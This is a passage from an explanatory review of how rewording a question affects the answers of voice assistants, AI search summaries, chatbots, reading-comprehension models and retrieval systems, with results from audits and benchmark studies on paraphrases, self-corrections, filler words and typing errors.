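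Amazon deployed only wh-transformation in the live assistant, because applying two operations in sequence would have doubled the delay. Some customers who received answers this way rated their relevance. Faustini and colleagues report that these ratings matched or exceeded those of the annotators, but they give no figures.

### Asking Alexa about the news

In *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021) report asking a smart speaker running Amazon's Alexa 1,112 questions in the autumn of 2019. To find natural wordings, they first asked 111 crowd workers how they would ask Alexa about various topics in the news. From the 2,160 suggestions, they chose four common phrasings that fit almost any topic. Every evening for two weeks, they asked about each of the day's top twenty trending Google searches in all four phrasings.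 They used a synthetic voice to keep accent and tone the same, and asked the questions in random order, a minute apart.

In a small pilot, when the researchers left the preposition out of "What is going on in Indiana?", Alexa often replied that it did not understand or was not sure. They do not report how often this happened, but in the main test they chose every preposition by hand to avoid the problem.

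Alexa responded to 92.1% of the questions, but this counts "Sorry, I'm not sure about that" as a response. The researchers judged that Alexa had understood the topic in 75.9% of the responses, mainly by testing whether Amazon's transcription software recognised the topic's name. Of the questions that Alexa understood, 71.6% got a relevant response, 16.0% an irrelevant one and 12.4% an apology or something equally uninformative. Overall, Alexa understood and gave a relevant response to half of the questions (556 of 1,112).

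| Phrasing | Responded | Understood, of those responses | Relevant, of those understood | Relevant and up to date, of those understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you tell me about … | 93.5% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| What happened to … | 91.7% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| What is going on with … | 89.6% | 76.7% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
| What is new with … | 93.5% | 75.0% | 61.5% | 57.9% |

The best and worst phrasings differ in relevance by 18.6 points, too large a gap to be chance with almost 200 understood questions in each group. But these two phrasings ask for different things. A short biography is a good answer to "Can you tell me about Jeff Sessions?" and a poor one to "What is new with Jeff Sessions?" Alexa answered the first from Wikipedia and found nothing for the second. Sessions, a former US attorney general, was in the news at the time, so there was news to find, but Alexa may have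 failed because it lacked recent news rather than because of the wording.

The relevance measure also favoured the first two phrasings. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos counted a response as relevant if it concerned the right person or thing, so an encyclopedia entry could count as a relevant response to "What happened to …".

"What is going on with …" and "What is new with …" are much closer to paraphrases. Their relevance rates differ by five points, about what chance would produce in samples of this size. Even when overall rates are similar, one wording can get a relevant answer on a particular topic when the other doesn't, and the paper contains one likely case. When asked what was new with the impeachment, Alexa reported that two State Department officials were about to testify in the inquiry into President Trump. When asked what was going on with the impeachment, it read from a Wikipedia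 article about the history of impeachment in the United States. Both wordings ask for the latest news, which Alexa evidently had access to.

The topic made more difference than the phrasing. Among understood questions, 87.0% of those about sports got a relevant response, compared with 54.0% of those about entertainment. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos asked about every topic in all four phrasings. If they had asked about sports in one phrasing and films in another, the difference between topics would have looked like a large effect of phrasing.

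### AI summaries above search results

Since 2024 Google has placed *AI Overviews*, answers that a language model writes from web pages, at the top of many search results. The share of searches that get an overview is a kind of answer rate. A person who doesn't get one still sees the ordinary links, so a missing overview is less serious than no answer from a voice assistant.

People who type full questions into Google see AI overviews much more often. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied the searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. About 18% produced an overview. Searches were more likely to produce one if they were longer, began with a question word, or contained both a noun and a verb. A year later, in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches and got an overview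 for 64.7% of those phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the rest. The rate was 84.3% for searches starting with "how" and 47.9% for those starting with "who". Among searches that were not questions, the rate rose from 3.4% for two words to 38.7% for six or more.

However, these comparisons are between different searches. Someone who types the name of a football team probably wants the score or the club's website, while someone who types "how" usually wants an explanation. About half of the trending searches were about sports, and Google may well show fewer overviews for those because of what people want from them, regardless of the wording.

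In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They took 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google and used a language model to reduce each one to keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". In December 2025, Google showed an overview for 86.2% of the full questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions. This 9.7-point difference is far smaller than the 55-point gap between questions and other searches in the trending data. The two studies used different searches, but the comparison suggests that most of the larger gap came from differences in what people wanted to know.

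Even the 9.7 points may overstate the effect of form, because keywords can leave out what the person wants to know. Someone who types "first cell phone call" could want the date, the caller or the whole story. The researchers checked by hand that 50 of the generated queries, not all of them keyword queries, kept the original topic, but a query can keep the topic while the information sought changes. On the other hand, the figure is a net difference, so more than 9.7% of the questions may have gained or lost an overview.

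Grossman and colleagues also made small edits to 200 queries without changing their meaning. They contracted "what is" to "what's" or the reverse, abbreviated a term such as "United States" or spelled it out, or added or removed a question mark. They then compared the lists of sources before and after the edits using *rank-biased overlap*, a score that ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists and gives most weight to the top places. For comparison, they had run a sample of 100 queries twice without changes.

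| System | Same query twice | Before and after a small edit | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary results | 0.86 | 0.74 | 14% |
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot model | 0.52 | 0.50 | 4% |

The edits changed the sources of AI Overviews the most. Gemini's sources changed hardly more after an edit than between two identical requests, but they already varied so much that rewording could add little. Part of the drop in overlap could also come from differences between the 200 edited queries and the 100 unedited ones. More importantly, an answer can stay correct when its sources change, since two websites can both give the right height for Mount Kenya. The researchers found that summaries shared fewer words when their sources overlapped less, but they did not grade the summaries for accuracy.

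### Health questions

The wording of a health question can affect whether a person gets a direct answer. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) worded each of 157 yes-no questions about pregnancy and baby care in three ways, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" A full answer to the "safe" version also answers the "unsafe" version, although the correct short reply changes from yes to no. The "can" version is very close in meaning to the "safe" version.

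In April 2025, an overview appeared for 86.6% of the "unsafe" versions, 86.0% of the neutral ones and 76.4% of the "safe" ones. For 118 of the 157 questions, all three versions got one. Between 19 and 37 questions (12% to 24%) therefore got an overview for some wordings but not others.

*Featured snippets*, short passages that Google copies from a single web page, depended much more on the wording. They appeared for 48.4% of the "unsafe" versions and 24.8% of the neutral ones, and only 8 questions had one in all three versions. So at least 68 of the 157 questions (43%) had a snippet for the "unsafe" version but not for both of the others. This may be because web pages about what to avoid in pregnancy use words like "unsafe" more often, giving Google more passages that match. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between searches, but the comparison did not repeat searches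 with the same wording to measure this.

Hu and colleagues also worried that an overview might lean towards whatever the question implied, so that a parent who asked whether something was safe would read mostly reassurance. Annotators labelled the overviews for the 118 questions as mainly positive, mainly negative or neutral, and these labels had no statistically significant link with the wording (p = 0.08). That is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result does not rule out a modest tendency.

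Rewording can also bring back an answer that a company meant to remove. In January 2026 Google withdrew its overviews for searches such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" after the Guardian reported that some of Google's health summaries were misleading. According to Storyboard18, the liver summaries did not account for sex, age, ethnicity or nationality, so people with abnormal results could have believed they were healthy. But The Independent reported that overviews still appeared for slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). Google said it was reviewing these examples.

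Storyboard18 reports that checks several hours after the Guardian's article found no overview for any of the variations tested. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found that the original searches had none two days after the article. These results are consistent with Google first blocking particular wordings and then extending the block to others, but a handful of searches by journalists can't establish that. If that is what happened, Google was blocking individual wordings even though the danger came from the information need they shared.

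The language of a search can matter far more than its phrasing. According to *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), the Chinese search engine Baidu produced an AI overview for 82.0% of 500 Chinese queries and 4.0% of 500 English ones, while Google produced one for about 97% in both languages. These rates count blocked requests and errors as missing overviews. Baidu's gap is probably due to it offering the feature mainly in Chinese, which has little to do with how well it understands a question.

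### Chatbots and the problem of repetition

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time it is asked, so a difference between the answers to two wordings may not be due to the wording. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) measured this variation in *Ask Again*. In July 2026 they sent 200 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. All the questions called for a list, such as three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. They sent each question to each system 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, and collected 60,000 responses.

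Two responses to the same request named different first items 32% of the time. If an auditor asked each question once in each of two wordings and the first item differed in 35% of cases, almost all of those differences could have occurred without any rewording. Faghih and colleagues could turn off the random choice of words in their tests, but the public websites have no such setting.

The 32% would be too high a baseline for factual questions such as how tall Mount Kenya is. Many of the prompts asked for recommendations, where several lists can be equally good, and answers to objective questions were noticeably more stable. Stability also differed greatly between questions, and neither the topic nor the other features the researchers coded explained much of this variation. An auditor therefore needs to repeat each wording of each question many times rather than use an average from another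 study.

Of the 59,347 responses that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues analysed, only 168 were refusals and 592 were requests for clarification, together about 1.3%. For questions of this kind, a current chatbot's answer rate is so close to 100% that rewording can hardly raise it. Any effect of wording would have to show up in the content of the answers. Grading content takes more work than counting unanswered questions, as Amazon could do with its voice assistant.

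What should count as a failure can also be unclear. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) proposes testing chatbots with the same prompts rewritten in different dialects, and advises auditors to define good service before they begin. A customer service chatbot that won't answer a direct question is probably failing the customer, but a tutoring chatbot that does the same may be working as intended if its makers have instructed it not to give the solution away.

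### Finding the part that failed

Real customers asked the questions in Amazon's logs, and the liver searches concerned medical tests that people might act on. Laboratory experiments on question-answering systems rarely have either advantage. But even the company that runs a system would find it hard to tell from such evidence which stage went wrong.

Faustini and colleagues studied only what they call retrieval failures. But they define answerability by the system's confidence, so these failures may include cases in which the search had found the right text. When a repaired question succeeds, the repair may have brought in a new text or raised the score of one already found. They do not report how often each happened.

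In the Alexa audit, speech recognition can't explain the differences between phrasings, because Alexa understood almost the same share of questions in all four, between 75.0% and 76.7%. The causes after speech recognition can only be guessed at. For example, when asked what was going on with the impeachment, Alexa may have searched only an encyclopedia, or it may have searched the news as well and ranked Wikipedia higher.

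Hu and colleagues examined the code of Google's result pages and found that, for 157 of their 1,508 searches, it contained a complete overview that Google did not display. The system had searched and written an answer, but a later step had withheld it. The hidden overviews were worse on average, with 16% barely relevant to the search, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. A missing overview can therefore be a deliberate and sensible decision, but an auditor who looks only at the screen would count it as a failure to answer.

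ChatGPT and Perplexity show some of the searches they run before answering. When two ChatGPT responses to the same prompt used the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists were more alike but still not identical, with a rank-biased overlap of 0.82 compared with 0.73 overall. The remaining variation may arise when the model writes its answer, or it may come from pages the model read but didn't cite. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues conclude that the visible searches and citations can't distinguish between these explanations. Giving the model the same text each time would separate them, but the public websites don't allow that.

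## Reading tests with the passage held fixed

In reading tests, researchers give the system a passage that contains the answer and change only the wording of the question. If the system answers one wording but not another, retrieval cannot be the cause.

Most of these tests use SQuAD, a collection of questions that people wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. In the first version, SQuAD 1.1, every question has an answer in its paragraph. SQuAD 2.0 adds about 50,000 questions that sound plausible but can't be answered from the paragraph, and a system should leave these unanswered.

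Researchers score the readers in two ways. *Exact match* is the share of questions for which the reader's answer is identical to a reference answer. *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of words in the reader's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that also occur in the reader's answer. If a reader answers "5,199" and the reference is "5,199 metres", then P = 1 and R = 0.5, so F1 is 0.67, usually written as 67. The same answer scores 0 on exact match.

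### Close paraphrases and misleading ones

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, made two sets of reworded questions from SQuAD 1.1. For the first, they trained a neural network on about 630,000 pairs of similar questions to reword a question using a suggested word or phrase from a database of paraphrases. In a question about what kind of measures the European Court of Justice cannot uphold, the network changed "incompatible with" to "inconsistent with". Two crowd workers rated each of 3,000 such rewordings. Gan and Ng kept only rewordings that both workers agreed meant the same as the original, with at most one per original question, which left 1,062. They did not look at any reader's answers while making this set, so they did not select questions that cause failures.

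They wrote the second set of 56 questions by hand to be misleading. For each question, they found a wrong answer in the passage of the same kind as the right one, such as another year, and reworded the question using words near the wrong one.

Gan and Ng tested BERT, a Google language model that had outscored people on SQuAD, and two older reading models, DrQA and BiDAF. The table shows the models' exact-match scores.

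| Reader | Close paraphrases: original | Close paraphrases: reworded | Misleading set: original | Misleading set: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.6% | 79.8% | 82.1% | 57.1% |
| DrQA | 67.3% | 65.3% | 71.4% | 39.3% |
| BiDAF | 67.8% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 30.4% |

Each reader scored between 2 and 4 points lower on the close paraphrases. BERT answered 40 fewer of the 1,062 questions correctly overall, though more of its answers may have changed. A few imperfect paraphrases could explain part of such a small difference. For example, the network reworded "cannot uphold" as "has not been able to uphold", which describes the court's record rather than its powers.

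Other failures are harder to excuse. One passage contains the words "the growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe flattened". The system answered "flattened" when asked what "was happening to" subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe, but "growth" when asked what "was going on with" them.

Scores fell by 25 to 45 points on the misleading questions. BERT's correct answers dropped from 46 out of 56 to 32. The drop is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain because there were so few questions.

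One of these questions is about the television series *Doctor Who*. The passage says that "826 Doctor Who instalments have been televised since 1963". It later says that, starting with a 2009 special, "the series was filmed in 1080i for HDTV". Both wordings below ask when the series began to appear in HDTV, so the answer to both is 2009.

| Question | Words shared with the text about 1963 | Words shared with the text about 2009 | Predicted answer |
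|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV? | Doctor, Who | in, HDTV | 2009 |
| Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV? | since, Doctor, Who, been, televised | in, HDTV | 1963 |

The rewording adds three words that appear beside the wrong year in the passage, which can mislead a reader that relies on word overlap. But the first question shares two words with each part of the passage, so counting shared words can't explain why the prediction was right. The reader may also have connected "begin" with "starting", a clue that the second wording removes.

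Gan and Ng then retrained the readers with 25,000 extra questions that their network had reworded. Exact match on the close paraphrases rose by 1.0 point for BERT, 2.1 for DrQA and 2.4 for BiDAF. For the misleading set, they used extra training questions containing phrases taken from near wrong candidate answers. BERT's correct answers rose from 32 to 39, BiDAF's from 17 to 22 and DrQA's from 22 to 23. Scores on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 0.2 to 1.4 points in every case, so the extra training seems to have helped specifically with unfamiliar wordings.

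Systems may do worse on the close paraphrases partly because the paraphrases drop helpful words that the original questions had borrowed from the passage. People who have not seen the passage could not borrow its words when asking their questions.

Small changes to the passage that aren't designed to mislead also have little effect. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations! (2025)* kept the question fixed and tested natural edits to SQuAD passages. BERT-type models lost at most 3.06% of their F1 score.

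### Contractions, question marks and filler words

Even trivial changes can flip an answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for such changes automatically. They reworded questions by *round-trip translation*, which means translating a question into another language and back, and picked out the rewordings that changed a correct answer. They turned these into search-and-replace rules, dropped rules that a program judged likely to change the meaning, and selected the ones that flipped the most answers. These are some of the rules they found for BiDAF on SQuAD:

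| Change | Example of an original question | Answer before | Answer after | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What has" or "What is" to "What's" | What has been the result of this publicity? | increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct | teacher misconduct | 2% |
| "What" to "Which" before a noun | What health problem did Tesla have in 1879? | nervous breakdown | relations | 1% |
| "And" added at the start | What did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor | laboratory | 2% |
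| "?" to "??" | How long is the Rhine? | 1,230 km | more than 1,050,000 | 3% |

A second question mark adds no word that could match the passage, so word overlap can't be the only reason that phrasing affects reading models' answers. BiDAF's training data probably contained few questions that ended in two question marks.

The percentages count only correct answers that became wrong. The same rule may have corrected other answers, so the net loss could be smaller. Ribeiro and colleagues also searched for the most damaging rules, so a typical small change should do less harm. Some of the answers counted as wrong may also be right. When "What is" became "What's" in a question about another name for a fish, the answer changed from "chum salmon" to "keta", which is a name for the same fish.

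In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained a separate BERT reader on each of five question collections, then inserted "really", "definitely" or "actually" at random before the main verb of each test question. They did not search for changes that would cause errors.

| Collection | F1, original | F1, with a filler word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 6.1 |
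| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 67.6 | 5.9 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 54.8 | 5.3 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 56.5 | 2.2 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 31.2 | 2.1 |

The paper's text gives the losses as 2 to 5 points, but its table shows losses of up to 6.1. Adding a filler word leaves the question's other words in place, so these losses don't come from removing words that the question shared with the passage. The loss on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches by people who had not seen the passage, was almost as large as the loss on SQuAD.

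Filler words can carry meaning, however. "Who really was the Norse leader?" suggests that the obvious candidate is wrong, and a reader that is allowed to give no answer might reasonably become more cautious. Sen and Saffari do not report how much of the loss came from wrong answers and how much from missing ones.

Another of their tests shows that a single word can lead a reader to give no answer. They negated the questions, for example by changing "was" to "wasn't", and checked how often the readers still gave the original answer. The SQuAD reader almost never did, with an F1 of 2.0 against the original answers. It had probably learned to treat "n't" as a sign that it should not answer, rather than to understand the negation, because 85% of the questions containing "n't" in SQuAD's training data had no answer in the passage. The Natural Questions reader, whose training data had no such strong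 pattern, usually still gave the original answer, with an F1 of 68.9.

### Self-corrections and missing answers

People often correct themselves while speaking, and disfluencies caused some of the failures in Amazon's voice logs. For *Disfl-QA*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2021) had language experts add self-corrections to 11,825 questions from SQuAD 2.0. For example, "When were the Normans in Normandy?" became "From which countries no tell me when were the Normans in Normandy?" A second group of raters judged 96.0% of the new questions equivalent to the originals and 88.5% natural, and the experts revised the rest.

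The experts used the passage to find distracting words, so the abandoned part of a question often has an answer of its own. T5, another Google language model, answered the first version of the Normandy question correctly with "10th and 11th centuries". It answered the second with "Denmark, Iceland and Norway", which is the answer to the abandoned question.

Gupta and colleagues tested some reading models trained on SQuAD 2.0 to recognize when to give no answer, and others trained only on answerable questions and always required to answer. None had been trained on self-corrections.

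| Reader | Type of question | F1, original | F1, with self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, may give no answer | answerable | 83.9 | 41.0 |
| BERT, may give no answer | unanswerable | 70.6 | 76.0 |
| T5, may give no answer | answerable | 91.4 | 35.3 |
| T5, may give no answer | unanswerable | 87.7 | 90.1 |
| BERT, must answer | answerable | 89.6 | 78.9 |
| T5, must answer | answerable | 93.7 | 80.4 |

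The better scores on unanswerable questions do not mean that the readers understood these questions better, because a reader that never answered anything would score 100 on them. On answerable questions, T5 wrongly gave no answer 71 times with the original wordings and 1,091 times with the self-corrections. The number of wrong answers it gave hardly changed, from 150 to 168.

The published scores imply that about 1,890 of the 3,643 test questions were answerable. By that count, the share of answerable questions that T5 wrongly left unanswered rose from about 4% to 58%, and its answer rate on the whole test fell from about 56% to 27%. Although T5 answered fewer questions, its answers were also less often correct, falling from roughly 82% correct before the change to 65% after it.

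Gupta and colleagues think that self-corrections make answerable questions resemble unanswerable ones. This is plausible. The writers of SQuAD's unanswerable questions made them look like answerable ones, so a reader has to watch for details that don't fit the passage, and a self-correction adds such a detail.

The readers that had to answer lost 11 to 13 points on answerable questions, while those that could decline lost 43 to 56. The two groups had different training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that T5 often declined to answer when it could have picked out the right phrase.

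Training T5 on 7,182 questions with self-corrections removed most of the problem, raising its F1 on answerable questions from 35.3 to 86.4. Having a second model clean up each question before T5 answered it worked about equally well, but only if that model had trained on the same kind of self-correction. A tool trained on telephone conversations recovered only about 4 of the 28 points that T5 had lost overall.

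Ordinary speech would probably cause smaller losses than this test did. Corrections and restarts make up more than 90% of the test's disfluencies, while more than half of those in a widely used collection of telephone calls are repetitions, which are easier to handle. The experts were also told to make the questions challenging.

### What a short passage hides

SQuAD passages average 120 words and are reliably about the right subject. A deployed system may retrieve several passages, some irrelevant, which gives a reworded question more wrong candidates to match. Passage length alone does not seem to determine how much phrasing matters, though. NewsQA and TriviaQA passages average more than 700 words, and filler words hurt performance no more there than on SQuAD.

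A reader may need very little of the question, as the test of incomplete follow-up questions showed. When Sen and Saffari gave their Natural Questions reader only the first word of each question, its F1 was still 50.3, compared with 73.5 for the full question. Average losses therefore understate the effect of phrasing on questions where the reader has to choose between similar details, as the *Doctor Who* example shows.

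### Tests since 2025

No one appears to have published a test that rewords questions over a fixed passage for the leading language models of 2025 or 2026. *Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (Yadav, Harjule and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on BERT and three models derived from it. RoBERTa gave the most consistent answers, and two smaller models, ALBERT and DistilBERT, were much less consistent.

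The closest test of a chatbot model is in *MultiQ&A* (Cho and Watson, 2025), which used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. The model reworded each question in five "radically different ways", then answered the original and each rewording separately. The test used answerable SQuAD questions, both with and without the passage.

| Result on SQuAD validation questions | With the passage | Without the passage |
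|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original wording | 95.2% | 25.4% |
| Average over all six wordings | 90.6% | 22.9% |
| Correct in every wording | 74.5% | 10.2% |
| Correct in at least one wording | 98.8% | 37.9% |

Having the passage to read evidently made the model's answers much less sensitive to wording. With the passage, 78% of its correct answers to the original questions stayed correct in all five rewordings, compared with 40% without it.

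The averages imply that accuracy with the passage was about 5.5 points lower on the rewordings than on the originals. BERT lost less on Gan and Ng's close paraphrases, but this doesn't show that the newer model was more sensitive, because the rewordings were much freer and Cho and Watson report no human check of their meaning. In one of their published examples, from a different collection, a question about which organisms break down dead plants in moist forests became one about which type of forest those organisms live in. The model also chose the words of its answers partly at random, so some answers would have changed even if the questions had not.

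Tests with other designs suggest that newer models handle some of these changes better. In *VocalBench-DF (2025)*, a speech recogniser combined with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, was about as accurate when speakers corrected themselves as when they did not. Models that process speech directly did worse. The GPT-4o result is the best sign that the kind of self-correction T5 failed on has become less of a problem, although the test did not involve reading a fixed passage.

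The evidence on paraphrases is mixed. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions in three ways and recorded the largest of the three losses on each of six benchmarks. These losses averaged 0.4 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. Changes such as typos and altered spacing lowered the two models' scores more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports an average loss of 9.3 points from keyboard errors, for the later GPT-5.4. Most of these questions come without a passage, so a model can lose points by recalling facts or reasoning less well, rather than by misreading a text.

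In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on reworded questions from RACE, a set of school reading exams. But the prompt they print contains only the question and four options, not the passage, so a test that uses RACE questions may not be a reading test.

The effect on reading has therefore shrunk by an unknown number of points. Researchers could run Gan and Ng's questions and Disfl-QA, which are both public, on a current model. They would also need new passages, because current models have probably seen much of SQuAD in training and may know the answers without reading the passages.

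## Retrieval tests with many wordings of one need

A retrieval test measures only the search step. Researchers search one collection of texts with several wordings of the same information need and compare the ranked lists, using assessors' judgments of which texts are relevant. The system doesn't write an answer, so a worse result can't come from misreading a passage.

Most of these tests score the top ten results. *Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant text, or 0 if none appears in the top ten. Researchers call its average over all queries MRR@10. Another score, *nDCG@10*, divides the relevance of each result by log₂(position + 1), adds up the ten values and divides the total by the highest possible total. Suppose that only one passage in a collection gives the height of Mount Kenya:

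| Position of the passage | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@10 | In the top 5 | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.39 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | no | yes |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |

A rewording that moves the relevant passage from first to second place halves its reciprocal rank, but a language model that reads the top five passages still receives it.

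### How differently people word a search

For *UQV100*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2016) collected crowd workers' own wordings in response to short stories about 100 needs from NIST's web search contests, with about 108 workers for each story. Penha and colleagues derived their categories of query variation from this data. In one story, the reader dreams of a fishing holiday in Maryland, thinks a licence may be necessary, and is asked, "How do you get one?" The pronoun is deliberate, because naming the thing wanted would also supply the words to search for.

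After spelling correction, the fishing story had 53 wordings. The most popular, "maryland fishing license", came from only 14 people. Some people asked a different question, such as "is a fishing license needed in maryland". Scores in UQV100 therefore differ between wordings partly because people asked for different things.

In *Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations* (2017), Bailey and colleagues ran these queries through five search systems and scored the results from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the highest-ranked results. One system averaged 0.405 over all the wordings, 0.474 with the most popular wording of each need, and 0.712 with the best wording. With the most popular wordings, the five systems averaged 0.474 and the best of them scored 0.487.

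The 0.712 exaggerates how much wording matters, because the researchers picked the best wording for each need after seeing the scores but had to pick a single best system for all needs. Using the popular wording allows a fairer comparison, since popularity did not depend on the scores. It gained 0.069 over an average wording, about five times the 0.013 that the best system gained over an average one.

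In *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* (2015), Bailey and colleagues compared how wording and the choice of system affect retrieval scores. They collected about 44 queries for each of 180 needs and analysed the scores on two older test collections. Wording accounted for 53% to 59% of the variation that remained after allowing for the system and the need. The corresponding share for the choice of system was 19% to 28%.

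These percentages probably overstate the effect of wording too. The analysis included thousands of wordings but only about 150 systems, and a factor with more values tends to account for more variation even by chance. The relevance judgements also favoured the official queries. Assessors had mainly judged texts that the contest systems found, and unjudged texts counted as irrelevant. If all the unjudged texts had been relevant, the scores of the new wordings would have risen by an average of 0.15 on one collection and 0.24 on the other, compared with 0.04 and 0.06 for the contest systems.

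For UQV100, crowd workers judged texts retrieved with the new wordings, which reduces this problem but takes a lot of work. In *Judgment Pool Effects Caused by Query Variations*, Moffat (2016) found that the number of texts that need judging depends as much on the number of wordings as on the number of systems.

### Generated variants with a check by hand

Penha and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of rewording do the damage. After deriving their categories from 100 pairs of UQV100 queries, they labelled another 550 pairs. About 33% of the labelled changes replaced words without changing the meaning, 18% switched between a question and keywords, and 6% changed the word order. The rest changed the meaning. (The paper's text gives the 33% to the switch between questions and keywords, but its table gives it to replaced words.)

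They then used ten automatic methods to produce variants of 43 web search queries and 200 longer, open-ended questions from the ANTIQUE collection. They accepted typing errors and swapped words without review as long as the query had changed. For the other methods, they checked by hand that each variant kept the meaning and changed only what it was supposed to. When a variant failed, they used the original query instead, so methods with many failures look less harmful than they are.

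Penha and colleagues tested seven search pipelines. Two of them, BM25 and a version of it that adds words to the query, relied on matching words. The other five were neural *re-rankers*, which reordered BM25's top 100 results. No pipeline used embeddings to search the whole collection. The table shows the average loss in nDCG@10 across all seven, calculated from the published scores.

| Change | Usable variants of 43 web queries | Loss | Usable variants of 200 ANTIQUE questions | Loss |
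|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error (average of three methods) | 42 or 43 | 44% | 182 to 199 | 28% |
| Function words removed | 37 | 2% | 199 | 2% |
| Question cut down to a title by a language model | 35 | 18% | 136 | 28% |
| Two words swapped | 43 | 1% | 200 | 1% |
| Round-trip translation | 23 | 18% | 93 | 27% |
| Rewording by a language model | 26 | 3% | 105 | 4% |
| Synonym chosen with word embeddings | 27 | 25% | 124 | 19% |
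| Synonym from WordNet | 16 | 27% | 71 | 19% |

On the web queries, typing errors lowered scores by an average of 44%, replaced words by 18%, switching to keywords by 10% and changing word order by 1%. The average for replaced words combines very different results. WordNet synonyms changed only 16 of the 43 queries but lowered the overall score by 27%, so scores on those 16 must have fallen sharply. Rewording by a language model lowered the overall score by only 3%. The model was trained on pairs such as "How do you start a bakery?" and "How can one start a bakery business?", which keep the words that matter most to a search.

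Swapping two words in a query did not change BM25's scores, because its formula ignores word order, and it barely changed the re-rankers' average scores. Scores on individual queries could still fall. For example, the BERT-based re-ranker's score fell by 46% when "right pelvic pain causes" became "causes pelvic pain right".

To locate the failure, Penha and colleagues gave BM25 the original query and gave the variant only to the re-rankers. The average loss fell from about 20% to about 9%, so more than half of it came from BM25's failure to retrieve good candidates. The remaining 9% arose even though the re-rankers received the same candidates as they did for the original query. Some re-rankers, such as the one based on BERT, process the query and passage together, so this part of the loss resembles a comprehension failure, although it appears as a lower rank. Missing relevance judgements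 don't explain the losses, because the top ten contained slightly more judged texts for the variants than for the original queries.

### Typing errors in embedding search

Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, tested a retriever that searches with embeddings. They used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with Bing search queries, and put one typing error into each of 6,980 queries, always in a word of more than three letters.

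| System | MRR@10, original | MRR@10, one error | Relevant passages found in the top 1,000, original | Relevant passages found in the top 1,000, one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 85.7% | 69.6% |
| Embedding retriever | 0.296 | 0.141 | 94.0% | 71.2% |
| Embedding retriever, then BERT re-ranker | 0.379 | 0.250 | 94.0% | 71.2% |

The typing error reduced the embedding retriever's MRR@10 by 52% and BM25's by 36%, even though an embedding model can still use the intact pieces of a mistyped word. The embedding retriever still scored higher, but the error removed most of its lead. About 300 queries did better with the error, generally because it fell on an unimportant word.

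These figures may overstate how often a person would go without an answer. MS MARCO has an average of 1.1 marked passages per query, and a search that finds an equally good unmarked passage gets no credit. Many search engines also correct spelling before they search, so Bailey and colleagues passed the UQV100 queries through Bing's spelling service to imitate a live system. The losses in the table apply to a search component that receives the error uncorrected.

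The errors were artificial, but real ones can do the same harm. MS MARCO contains a few, including "sydeny climate". For that query, the embedding retriever's top 1,000 results did not include the relevant passage. *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) introduced a test set of real mistyped queries.

### Embedding models of 2024 and 2025

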